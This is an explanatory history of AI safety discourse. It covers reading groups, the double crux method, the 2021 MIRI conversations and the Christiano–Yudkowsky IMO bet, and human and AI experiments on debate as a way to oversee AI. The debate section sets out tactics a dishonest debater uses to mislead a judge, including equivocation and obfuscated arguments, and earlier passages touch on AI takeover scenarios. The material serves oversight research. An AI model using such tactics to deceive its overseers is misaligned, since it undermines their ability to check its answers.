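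Elsewhere in the thread, JoshuaFox argued that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs. Lumifer pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and JoshuaFox conceded that it was hard to tell.

Two other participants, diegocaleiro and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, discussed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. diegocaleiro thought this requirement was too strict, because an AI could steal, or take over only the world's armies. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought theft would work only if the AI's abilities jumped quickly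 and took everyone by surprise. diegocaleiro accepted Christiano's conditional claims and wrote that the two differed mainly on how likely the conditions were.

Grace asked why intelligence should suddenly explode when invested money grows only at a steady rate, a question left over from the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. SilentCal replied that a mind improving its own design would be a completely new kind of investment, and that modern growth, which looks steady today, would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. This is a good answer about the speed of growth, but it does not settle Hanson's point that the gains might spread across the whole economy.

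### Answering a published critic

For *Superintelligence 20*, Grace quoted at length from a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought Bostrom had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of giving an AI ethics. Davis argued that an AI that could manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he didn't see why it would then be hard to make the AI follow that morality. He suggested choosing admirable people who have died, so that the AI couldn't manipulate them, and telling it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

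One participant replied that if the instruction identified these people through books, the AI could rewrite the books. Another answered that a well-designed AI would care about the people themselves, however it had learned about them. Another problem was that superhuman technology would raise moral questions the dead had never considered. These replies dealt mostly with the details of Davis's plan. His main argument depends on the step from understanding morality to being motivated by it. The distinction between the three tasks, made in the same week's comments, shows where that step needs more support. Today's language models can describe ordinary morality well, so Davis seems right that an AI could understand it, but that doesn't settle whether the AI would be motivated by it.

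In March 2015 a LessWrong user announced a reading group modeled on this one, *Rationality from AI to Zombies online reading*, which covered a new edition of the Sequences with a thread every two weeks. The host later resigned after concluding that much of the material was actively harmful and that the community's worries about AI were causing deaths by delaying technology. This was a far more serious objection than any in the reruns. The volunteer who took over praised the host's format and offered to include opposing views of controversial essays, but did not respond to the objection.

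### A weekly meeting that turned into a debate

The AISafety.com Reading Group has lasted much longer. It meets online every Thursday evening, European time. People chat and introduce themselves, the host summarises an article for about half an hour, and then the group discusses it and chooses a text for the following week. In an older description, *AISafety.com Reading Group*, the routine is the same except that the summary takes 20 minutes, and people join on Skype by adding Søren Elverlin.

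By late 2026 the group had held at least 328 sessions. Weekly meetings without a break would take more than six years to reach that number, so the group must have started by 2020. Because the next text is chosen at the end of each meeting, members can follow an argument from one week to the next. *AISafety.com Reading Group session 327* covered Nina Panickssery's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone. The group turned to the book itself a week later.

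That session, announced in *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, covered the book's fourth chapter, which argues that training an AI towards a goal doesn't reliably give it that goal. A critic called Petr had written a long response to the chapter. He and the host prepared a joint presentation, after which the group planned to discuss the dispute point by point. The host wrote that the two had "put quite a bit of effort into trying to understand each other", although they still disagreed about the conclusion.

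This was a debate in most respects, but it had no vote or winner. The speakers had chosen their own sides, and they had to agree on how to present their disagreement before anyone else heard it. Members could also read Petr's critique beforehand, which gave them more time to judge it. The preparation evidently helped the speakers understand each other better, but they still disagreed. The book's authors weren't there, so an error in the host's account of the chapter might have gone unnoticed, though Petr had good reason to look for one.

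### Written threads and live meetings

Writing gives people time to check things. gallabytes could test the fable on real people, which nobody can do in the middle of a meeting. Yudkowsky made an arithmetic error at Jane Street and no one in the transcript corrected it, though anyone with a calculator could have caught it in a comment thread.

A thread also keeps the whole exchange, including the objections, so Kokotajlo could answer one about five years later, and readers can still see that the point about disease never got a proper answer. The AISafety.com group uploads its presentations to YouTube, which preserves the host's account of a text but not necessarily people's objections to it.

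The disadvantage of writing is that awkward questions are easy to ignore. In a meeting, the person who asked is waiting for an answer, and a host can ask for one.

Anyone could comment in Grace's group, at any hour and from any country, but a few people wrote a large share of the comments. About 45 people commented in the first week, and Grace and NxGenSentience together wrote around a quarter of the comments. By week 7 there were fewer than 20 commenters. Small live groups can spread the talking more evenly. The *AI Safety Philosophy Reading Group*, a more recent online programme, brings six or seven people together with a facilitator for 90 minutes. But everyone in a live group has to be free at the same time, and a confident speaker can still take over.

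### Why reading groups go wrong

*How to run a high-energy reading group*, a guide by an organiser of biosecurity meetups in the San Francisco Bay Area, describes a typical bad session. Of the six people at the table, two have skimmed the text and two haven't read it. Someone asks what surprised the others about the paper, one person leafs through their notes for an answer, and the rest stay quiet. The group has no shared knowledge of the text or clear question about it.

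The guide offers four arrangements, depending on how much reading the organiser can expect:

- Two people meet alone. If one of them hasn't done the reading they have to cancel, which is a strong incentive to do it.
- Up to about six people each take a role, such as summarising the text, bringing questions, choosing a passage or looking up a confusing term.
- One person presents to as many as 15 others, most of whom will only have skimmed the text. The presenter also looks for criticisms of it.
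- Everyone reads a few pages in silence at the meeting, for five or ten minutes at a time, and then talks about them.

In *AI Governance High Energy Reading Group 6*, a Toronto group on AI policy combined reading at the event with roles for anyone who wanted one. *Partitioned Book Club* suggests dividing a book's chapters among the members. This suits books whose chapters stand alone, but it would be a bad way to test the arguments in *Superintelligence*, where an objection to one chapter often depends on what Bostrom said in another.

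A commenter on the guide recommends addressing the lack of a clear question by splitting into groups of three or four and letting people vote on which questions to discuss. The commenter found that narrow questions work much better than broad ones. The philosophy group addresses the same problem by assigning readings that take different and sometimes opposite views of one question. University groups and cohort courses later built several of these remedies into a fixed timetable.

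Criticism can become a habit as well. Another commenter had seen academic groups attack good papers week after week, sometimes because the presenter had misunderstood them and the author wasn't there to explain. The commenter suspected that this makes doctoral students afraid to write their own papers. The joint presentation in session 328 reduces the risk, since the critic's account of the argument has to satisfy someone who believes it.

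Few organisers find out whether reading groups change what people think. *Reading group guide for EA groups* recommends a feedback form that includes a question about how much the discussion changed the participant's beliefs. This is an easy way to start, but participants answer just after an enjoyable conversation, when they may not remember exactly what they believed before. They could track the change by writing down a probability at the start and again at the end, which would take about a minute longer.

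## Searching for the claim that divides two people, 2012–2023

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their debate disagreeing about what to argue about. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit founded in 2012 that ran workshops on reasoning, taught an exercise for this problem called double crux. According to a 2016 CFAR essay, people in an argument usually guess which reasons support the other person's belief and attack those, while keeping quiet about the weak points in their own. They may spend ten minutes proving a point that was never going to change the listener's mind. In double crux, both people say openly what would change their minds.

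### The procedure

CFAR's example is a dispute about school uniforms. One person thinks pupils should wear them (claim A), and the other disagrees. They look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. B is their double crux if learning whether it is true would settle the question of uniforms for both of them.

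The procedure has five steps:

1. The two people pick a disagreement. It can be one of degree, with one of them 60 percent sure of something and the other 90 percent.
2. They define their terms and make the question concrete. Instead of asking whether someone should be more outgoing, they ask whether he should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday.
3. Each lists their own cruxes and they compare lists, or they search together by naming what would make them stop believing something.
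4. Each imagines that B has turned out true, and then false, and checks whether their view of A would really change.
5. They repeat the search, starting from B, until they reach something they can look up or test.

A story in the handbook version, Sabien's *Double Crux*, shows why the second step matters. In the 1950s a group of CIA analysts agreed to call something a "serious possibility" in a report. One of them, Sherman Kent, then discovered that his colleagues had meant probabilities from 20 to 80 percent.

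Sabien defines success in the exercise as both people accepting the same if-then statements, such as that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't otherwise. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they know what to investigate. The exercise requires good faith, and CFAR warns that when only one person knows the technique and the other is already angry, a request to discuss underlying reasons sounds like a trap.

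### What settling a crux does

Suppose that Ruth and Tom disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe (A), and that their double crux is whether advanced AI will develop goals of its own (B). Both give A a probability of 0.8 if B is true and 0.1 if B is false. Ruth gives B a probability of 0.9, and Tom gives it 0.2. Their probabilities for A follow by weighting the two cases:

- Ruth: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73
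- Tom: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

The gap of 0.49 is their disagreement about B (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7) multiplied by the difference B makes to A (0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7). If they learn for certain whether B is true, the first factor falls to zero and they will agree on A, at 0.8 if B is true or 0.1 if it is false.

Weaker evidence narrows the disagreement much less. Say they find a study whose result was four times as likely if B is false as if it is true. Ruth's probability for B falls from 0.9 to 0.69 and Tom's from 0.2 to 0.06, so their probabilities for A become 0.58 and 0.14. Both have responded correctly to the same study, but the gap between them on A has shrunk only from 0.49 to 0.44. This is a good reason to follow CFAR's advice and keep looking for a crux that someone can settle.

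The method fails if Ruth and Tom also disagree about how B affects the probability of A. Suppose Tom thinks that people could control an AI even if it had its own goals, so he gives A a probability of 0.3 if B is true and 0.225 if B is false. His initial probability for A is still 0.24, so the disagreement looks the same as before to an observer.

| | Ruth on A | Tom on A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
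| Before they settle B | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| B true, same view of how it bears on A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B false, same view | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B true, different views | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B false, different views | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.125, with Tom now higher |

If B turns out to be true, they end up slightly further apart than they began. The fourth step of the procedure should catch this, since Tom would notice that B hardly changes his view, but only if he is honest with himself.

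It also fails when a view rests on many small reasons. Suppose the gap between Ruth and Tom comes from eight independent reasons of equal weight, and they settle one of them in Ruth's favour. Tom then moves from 0.24 to about 0.29. CFAR's essay mentions people who have something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support their view. Such a person can lose three of them without changing their mind. The essay advises saying so and carrying on in whatever way seems best, which is sensible but doesn't give the two people a procedure to follow.

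People can check whether a belief is a real crux by comparing how sure they are of it with how sure they are of the conclusion it supports. If someone would give up A on learning that B is false, they can't consistently be surer of A than of B. So a person who is 90 percent sure of a catastrophe, but only 60 percent sure that AI will have its own goals, must have other reasons for expecting a catastrophe.

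### How often people find one

CFAR asked 124 workshop participants whether they had found a double crux on their first attempt, after about 20 minutes of practice in pairs with staff on hand, and 49 percent said they had. One of the people who taught the technique later accepted an estimate that only about 5 percent of disagreements have a real one. The reasoning was that if a belief has a single crux about a third of the time, both people will have one about a ninth of the time, and the two cruxes still have to match.

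Many participants probably counted something looser as a success. They had just learned the technique from people they admired and were keen for it to work. Those who found something rated their conversations 8.1 out of 10 on average, and those who didn't rated them 7.6. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking an opponent what would change their mind, whatever the answer. Nobody has compared double crux with an ordinary friendly conversation of the same length, and Sabien acknowledges in the chapter that the technique "has yet to receive formal study".

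Dan, a CFAR staff member, suggested that the technique should work especially well for disputes such as whether to revive LessWrong or build a new site, or what a start-up's two founders should concentrate on. The people in these cases mostly want the same thing and have to choose an action. Disputes about how machines that don't exist yet will behave in the long run are much harder. A reader of Sabien's chapter described another problem, in which several rationalists debated whether a surgeon was cutting correctly although none of them knew any medicine. They kept searching their own beliefs for a crux when they should have consulted a textbook.

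*Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* notes that the technique had hardly spread beyond people close to CFAR, perhaps because it is hard to learn without seeing examples. People later tried it in public at events and on forums, but the word "crux" spread much more widely than the exercise. By 2021, researchers arguing about AI risk routinely asked each other for cruxes.

### The conversations of late 2021

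In September 2021 MIRI set up Discord chat channels for people who disagreed about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Over the next three months Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argued there with the AI researchers Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah and others. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* describes the published logs as "deliberately highly unedited and raw".

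Soares moderated the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, who typed for about 90 minutes at a time and then took a break, when spectators could comment. Afterwards Ngo summarized both sides' arguments in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected the summary. At one point Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky predicted that methods for controlling AI "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to giving up. He meant that the methods were not on course to be good enough, and after trying another wording Ngo added "on our current trajectory".

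Yudkowsky later noted that he had come with points to make and Ngo with questions, so he sometimes looked evasive when he was only taking a while to answer. He also asked readers not to present any one reply as his main argument, because what he emphasised depended on what the other person doubted.

### Could a superhuman mathematician be harmless?

Their first conversation, on 5 September, began with a search for a crux about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). Ngo was more hopeful about alignment than Yudkowsky, partly because he expected AIs to end up doing most of the work. Yudkowsky replied that whoever first built a dangerously capable AI would have between three months and two years before others had one too. They would need to use theirs for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from destroying the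 world.

Ngo suggested that the pivotal act could be alignment research. Yudkowsky thought that this would require an especially dangerous AI, one that could write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo said this seemed to be a crux for him.

He then looked for Yudkowsky's crux by asking whether people could build an AI that understood the world far better than humans do but was much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky answered by analogy that nobody can train a system to drive red cars superbly without bringing it very close to driving blue ones, because the two skills are nearly the same. He thought that solving hard problems and gaining power over the world also had much more in common than people realised.

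Ngo offered the clearest counterexample he could find, an AI trained only to prove theorems. He expected it could far surpass humans without having any goals about the outside world. He cited GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, as partial evidence, because it could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky replied that humans do mathematics with the same abilities they use to chip hand axes and handle other people, so an AI that became skilled at proofs might well become skilled at those things too.

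But Yudkowsky also conceded a good deal. He imagined aliens offering a safe superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. One plausible plan, he wrote, would be to build a "shallow" AI that memorised a huge number of proof patterns and searched through them. He later said that a superhuman theorem-prover without goals would plausibly be much easier to build than a mathematician with goals. He added that if he knew of a pivotal act that needed only proofs, he would start working on it at once.

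Ngo and Yudkowsky were therefore fairly close on the claim Ngo had picked, but disagreed about what followed from it. Ngo saw theorem-proving as one end of a range that ran through ordinary science to alignment research. Yudkowsky thought the two ends were enormously far apart, and said he couldn't summarise Ngo's position fairly because he didn't understand why theorem-proving would tell them much about alignment. This is the second version of Ruth and Tom's problem, in which settling B doesn't reduce their disagreement.

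After the break they tried to work out what lay in between. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous than mathematics because a computer can check a proof, but people have to judge a scientific result. Yudkowsky accepted this reason and added that a scientific AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which involves planning. Ngo replied that these abilities come in degrees, and that an AI analysing a file of results from a particle collider needs far less of them than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI limited to such data might be less dangerous, but asked whether the point was much of a crux, since he couldn't think of a pivotal act that such an AI could perform.

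At one point, Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to a testable disagreement. Ngo imagined an AI that could run experiments for hours or days but lost track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to keep going. Yudkowsky brought up Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo said that a tenfold increase didn't surprise him and that a hundredfold one would surprise him a little. Neither would have surprised Yudkowsky. They could have turned this difference into a forecast, but they moved on.

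They finally got stuck because Yudkowsky couldn't explain his reasons. He believed that certain deep patterns of problem-solving underlie mathematics, science and seizing power, and Ngo asked more than once what they were. Yudkowsky said he had rarely managed to get this across to anyone. He suspected that people would have to work through exercises to see it, and he hadn't figured out which ones. Three days later he compared the people he argued with to inventors of perpetual motion machines, who answer each refutation with a more complicated design. The comparison may be fair, but it gave Ngo nothing to examine, whereas a physicist can show the inventor the law of thermodynamics that rules the machine out.

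Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's theory ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Such AIs now exist, but Yudkowsky had answered that his theory ruled out very little, so their success is only weak evidence against it. Their success also doesn't settle whether an AI can safely do everything else Ngo hoped for.

### Turning a dispute into probabilities

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about a different question, which was how AI would become powerful. Christiano thought developers already had roughly the right technology and would steadily improve it over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build human-level AI, and that once somebody worked it out, the AI would take the world by surprise and become dangerous very quickly.

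Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find conflicting forecasts that they could check in time, even though their views were so different. Yudkowsky listed events that he considered more likely in Christiano's world than in his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, but Christiano didn't expect either before the dangerous period. They came closer to finding a usable forecast when they discussed whether the world economy would double within four years before the end of the world, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end.

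The best dividing claim Yudkowsky and Christiano found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students have two days to solve six very hard problems. In November 2021 Yudkowsky saw a public forecast of about 8 percent that an AI would win gold by 2025, and said his own probability was at least 16 percent. Christiano, who had been at the contest in 2008, first put his at 4 percent. After going through ten years of past papers, he realised he had underestimated how often four correct solutions were enough for gold. He raised his estimate to 8 percent, and kept 4 percent for an AI solving the single hardest problem.

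Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest won gold under the usual time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put his own forecast at under 8 percent and Yudkowsky's at over 16 percent. He invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, but Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16 percent. They staked no money. A silver medal would not count for Yudkowsky, because Christiano thought silver or bronze considerably more likely than gold.

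Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his estimates, which few people in these debates have done so clearly. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. The odds roughly double in each case, from 1:3 to 2:3 and from 3:7 to 1:1.

Even this simple bet needed a lot of interpretation. In notes reproduced on a prediction market page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained how he would judge the 2025 contest. The AI would have four and a half hours for each day's problems and would get no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the questions, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. The deadline remained ambiguous because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025",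 which might allow an attempt months after the contest. Christiano would have given that version about 10 percent. At one point while the question was still open, traders put the chance of gold at 45 percent.

### What the gold medal showed

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the announcement on his blog. Google's AI also reached gold. The market rose to 93 percent and paid out, and Christiano confirmed the result. OpenAI's model missed the sixth problem, the hardest by Christiano's definition, so the feat he had given a 4 percent chance did not happen at that contest.

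Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a probability of 0.16 and Christiano gave it 0.08, so the result should double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. This matches the "1 bit of epistemic credit" that Christiano had promised him for a win, since one bit is a doubling of the odds. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, while someone who had trusted Christiano ten times as much as Yudkowsky should still trust him five times as much. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1.

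Even doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky's view is probably too much. Both men considered gold unlikely, and neither had spent more than a few hours on his forecast, so their estimates may reflect little of their larger theories. If a more careful version of Christiano's view had implied 14 percent, the ratio would have been only about 1.1. One reader proposed increasing Yudkowsky's weight by about 5 percent instead, and Christiano agreed that doubling it was unreasonable as advice to others.

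Before the 2025 contest, Christiano offered two explanations for his low estimate. He thought that people overrate the difficulty of things they are good at, and that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with. The second point applies to most bets between rivals, because anyone who makes many estimates will get some of them badly wrong, and an opponent looking for a bet will tend to choose one of those. Still, Christiano acknowledged that public progress in mathematics had come near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem-prover would get lucky in an easy year, but the winner was a language model, and the agreed question didn't distinguish between the two.

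In 2022 Christiano had warned that the result would mostly test one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He didn't think it would provide much evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem-proving. When the market resolved, a commenter said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

### Soares stops trying to agree

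In *Hashing out long-standing disagreements seems low-value to me*, Soares (2023) explains why he no longer spends much time trying to reach agreement with other leading researchers. He had been optimistic about it when he joined the field almost ten years earlier. By his very rough estimate, he then spent 100 hours on Christiano, 40 on Daniel Dewey, 30 on Nick Beckstead, 20 on Holden Karnofsky and 15 on Tom Davidson. The last four worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. The hours included reading and writing as well as talking.

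Soares considers Christiano one of the field's most impressive researchers, and Christiano had worked hard to understand MIRI's views. If the two could not come much closer to agreement in all that time, Soares argues, another hour with someone who knows those views less well is unlikely to achieve much. He had tried plain argument, facilitated discussion, slow written exchanges and live written debate, and none noticeably sped up progress. He adds that Christiano should probably regard him as stubborn too, and should hesitate to spend another hour on him.

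He still saw value in arguing, because writing down a view helps to refine it and an argument that fails to move its target may persuade a bystander. Clashes with opponents also expose weak arguments, and many small changes of mind may add up. People regularly told him that he had convinced them of something, but they were rarely as far from his views as Christiano was, and he couldn't recall ever convincing anyone on purpose. He no longer expected two people with entrenched views to reach agreement by shutting themselves in a room to argue.

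Soares had thought this since about 2017, so he presumably did not expect Ngo and Yudkowsky to converge when he moderated their conversations in 2021. It would be unfair to call the conversations a failure for not producing agreement. One commenter knew several people who had found the logs useful when they entered the field, because they could see why experts disagreed. A MIRI colleague of Soares ranked publishing the logs among the most obviously useful things the institute had done.

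Other commenters thought he had given up too early. One was surprised that he had spent so few hours, particularly with Karnofsky, on what might be the world's most important topic. The colleague replied that other people at MIRI had also put in time, and that spending a thousand hours on one person would take much of a year.

The sharpest challenge was that Soares had not tried better procedures. A commenter asked how many of the hours with Christiano had used double crux or involved anyone from CFAR. They also asked whether the participants had taken breaks of several days, so that each could change their mind in private, or had arranged for the winner to compensate the loser. Soares's list of methods includes none of these. The search for cruxes did get a fair trial in 2021, when Ngo asked Yudkowsky for his crux and Soares praised the pair's efforts to find one. The commenter's ideas for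 saving face still lacked a fair trial and seem worth testing, since Ngo and Yudkowsky typed in front of spectators, into a log that MIRI later published, which is a very uncomfortable place to admit a mistake. But there is no evidence that a private break would have helped, and Soares's experience suggests the effect would not be large.

Another participant reported some success with an asymmetric method, in which one person first learns both views thoroughly and then tries to match up the concepts and intuitions behind them. With this method, two people don't have to find the same crux at the same moment. It might also have suited the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and Ngo offered at one point to stop being sceptical and simply learn.

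One commenter thought the quarrels gave machine-learning engineers a good reason to ignore the field, because its members disagreed about basic matters and their theories had produced few distinctive predictions. Another proposed that opponents stop trying to agree, publish a joint list of experiments that would bear on their dispute, and set the argument aside until somebody had run them. That would work well for questions about existing AI systems. For other questions, Soares's post makes the discouraging observation that experienced people in the field already agree about most things that anyone can easily test.

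## Experiments on whether debate leads judges to the truth, 2018–2026

Soares tried several ways of arguing with Christiano, but he couldn't check whether any of them brought either man closer to the truth, because nobody knew who was right. From 2018, AI safety researchers began to study debates on questions with known answers. They did so because companies train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, which stops working once people can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two copies of an AI argue for different answers and that a human judge reward the winner. If someone asks where to go on holiday, for example, one copy might suggest Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that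 an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of any of this, but only has to assess the last point. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Researchers could test this claim on people before AI systems could debate well.

### Changing the rules after each failure

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI began testing whether debate leads judges to the truth. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which one person honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who didn't know the subject had to choose. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.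 They chose this target, which is much harder than doing slightly better than a comparison group, because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage.

Free-form debates failed the test, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or ask a new one, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team therefore made each debater state a few short claims, let the opponent object, and devoted the next round to a single disputed claim. Suppose the dishonest debater says that there are 9 prime numbers up to 20, when there are 8. He might defend this by saying that there are 5 up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. His opponent challenges the first count, so he has to split it into 3 primes up to 5 and 2 between 5 and 10. The judge can then check the few numbers between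 5 and 10 and find that only 7 is prime.

But the dishonest debater can reply that "between 5 and 10" includes 5. That makes the claim true, though he has counted 5 twice. The same trick worked in the physics debates. One debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice does sink lower, but the ice and the air together had displaced just as much water before. The dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made true whichever step was under attack, and the honest debater had difficulty explaining the switch to a judge in 250 characters.

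Cross-examination was the answer to this problem. A debater could question a copy of an AI opponent from earlier in the debate, before it knew which claim would be attacked. People can't be copied, so one version for human debaters used a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. If the two teammates gave different meanings, the judge would see the contradiction.

The rules also had to deal with probabilities. If a claim is 98 percent likely to be true, a dishonest debater who calls it 99.99 percent likely will look better 98 times out of 100 than an honest one who says 98 percent. The team stopped counting wins in such cases and used a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

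### Flaws that neither side can find

None of these rules solved the problem that Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument in which almost every step is true, and neither debater knows which step is false.

Suppose that F is false and the dishonest debater wants to defend it. He picks another claim, A, that seems about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

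1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second statement is false. If A is false, the first statement is false, while the second counts as true by the usual rules of logic. So exactly one is false, but an honest opponent who knows nothing about A can't tell which. The dishonest debater then defends each statement in the same way, which gives four statements, then eight. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2 percent chance of finding it.

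The honest debater can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been using, though they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. An expert who has seen many similar problems may sense that an argument approaches a problem in a messy way and still be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson.

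A reader suggested that each debater write out their whole argument first and then quote from the other's. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still lists obfuscated arguments as a problem for existing protocols that split a question into parts.

### Stories the judge has not read

Other researchers used an easier kind of question. QuALITY is a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them old science fiction stories. Each question has an agreed answer, which someone who hasn't read the text can rarely guess.

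For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer to a question about a story or a tempting wrong one, in up to 500 characters and with quotations from the story. They then gave 194 online workers, who could all search the story, 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. On about half the questions, the workers were right 68 percent of the time with the story alone, 73 percent when they also saw the quotations, and 72 percent when they saw both the quotations and the arguments. The other questions showed the same pattern. In a survey afterwards, almost a quarter of respondents said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

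The two arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they picked the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes for each decision. Judges were right 72 percent of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 75 percent with only the story and quotations. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the results showed no sign of a benefit.

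In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used a different design and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges answered questions about a story they could not see. Debaters could quote from it, and the software marked genuine quotations so that judges could rely on them. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. In the adviser sessions, judges questioned one person, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 adviser sessions. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4 for the adviser sessions.

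A judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability given to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is 90 percent sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected score. At 90 percent, another round improves the score only if it raises the probability of the right answer above about 93 percent. The penalty may have made judges hasty. In the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after one round a quarter of the time, before either side could answer the other, and the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story 46 percent of the time.

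The ten-point difference barely reached statistical significance. The team began the debates in February 2023 but developed the adviser sessions only in June, by which time some participants had changed and others had months of practice. That could explain part of the gap. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did the arguing, debate had no advantage: judges were right 78 percent of the time after a debate and 80 percent with a single adviser. GPT-4 was less persuasive than humans when arguing for the wrong answer as an adviser. Judges still chose the right answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when the dishonest adviser was human.

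In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI debaters more persuasive by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. After three rounds of debate, 21 trained human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent after questioning a single adviser and 60 percent with no help. AI judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the advisers were more persuasive. This is good evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the truth is in a text that the debaters can quote.

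### Turns, hidden text and quotations

Extra turns probably explain little of the change between 2022 and 2024. Rebuttals did not help Parrish's judges, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that AI judges were as accurate after one turn as after two.

Hiding the story from the judges mattered more. The judges in 2022 could search the story themselves, so debate had to improve on what they found. In the later experiments, judges learned about the story only from the debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes a similar limit in work with weak AI judges, where debate did not significantly beat asking the judge the question directly unless the debaters had information the judge lacked.

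Judges could trust verified quotations, which had also helped in 2022, when the arguments added nothing. But quotations can't account for the whole advantage of debate, because Michael's human advisers quoted more of the story per round than the debaters did and judges still made more mistakes with the advisers. An adviser can leave out the passage that would prove him wrong, while an opponent in a debate has every reason to quote it. In about half the adviser sessions that judges got wrong, they never managed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

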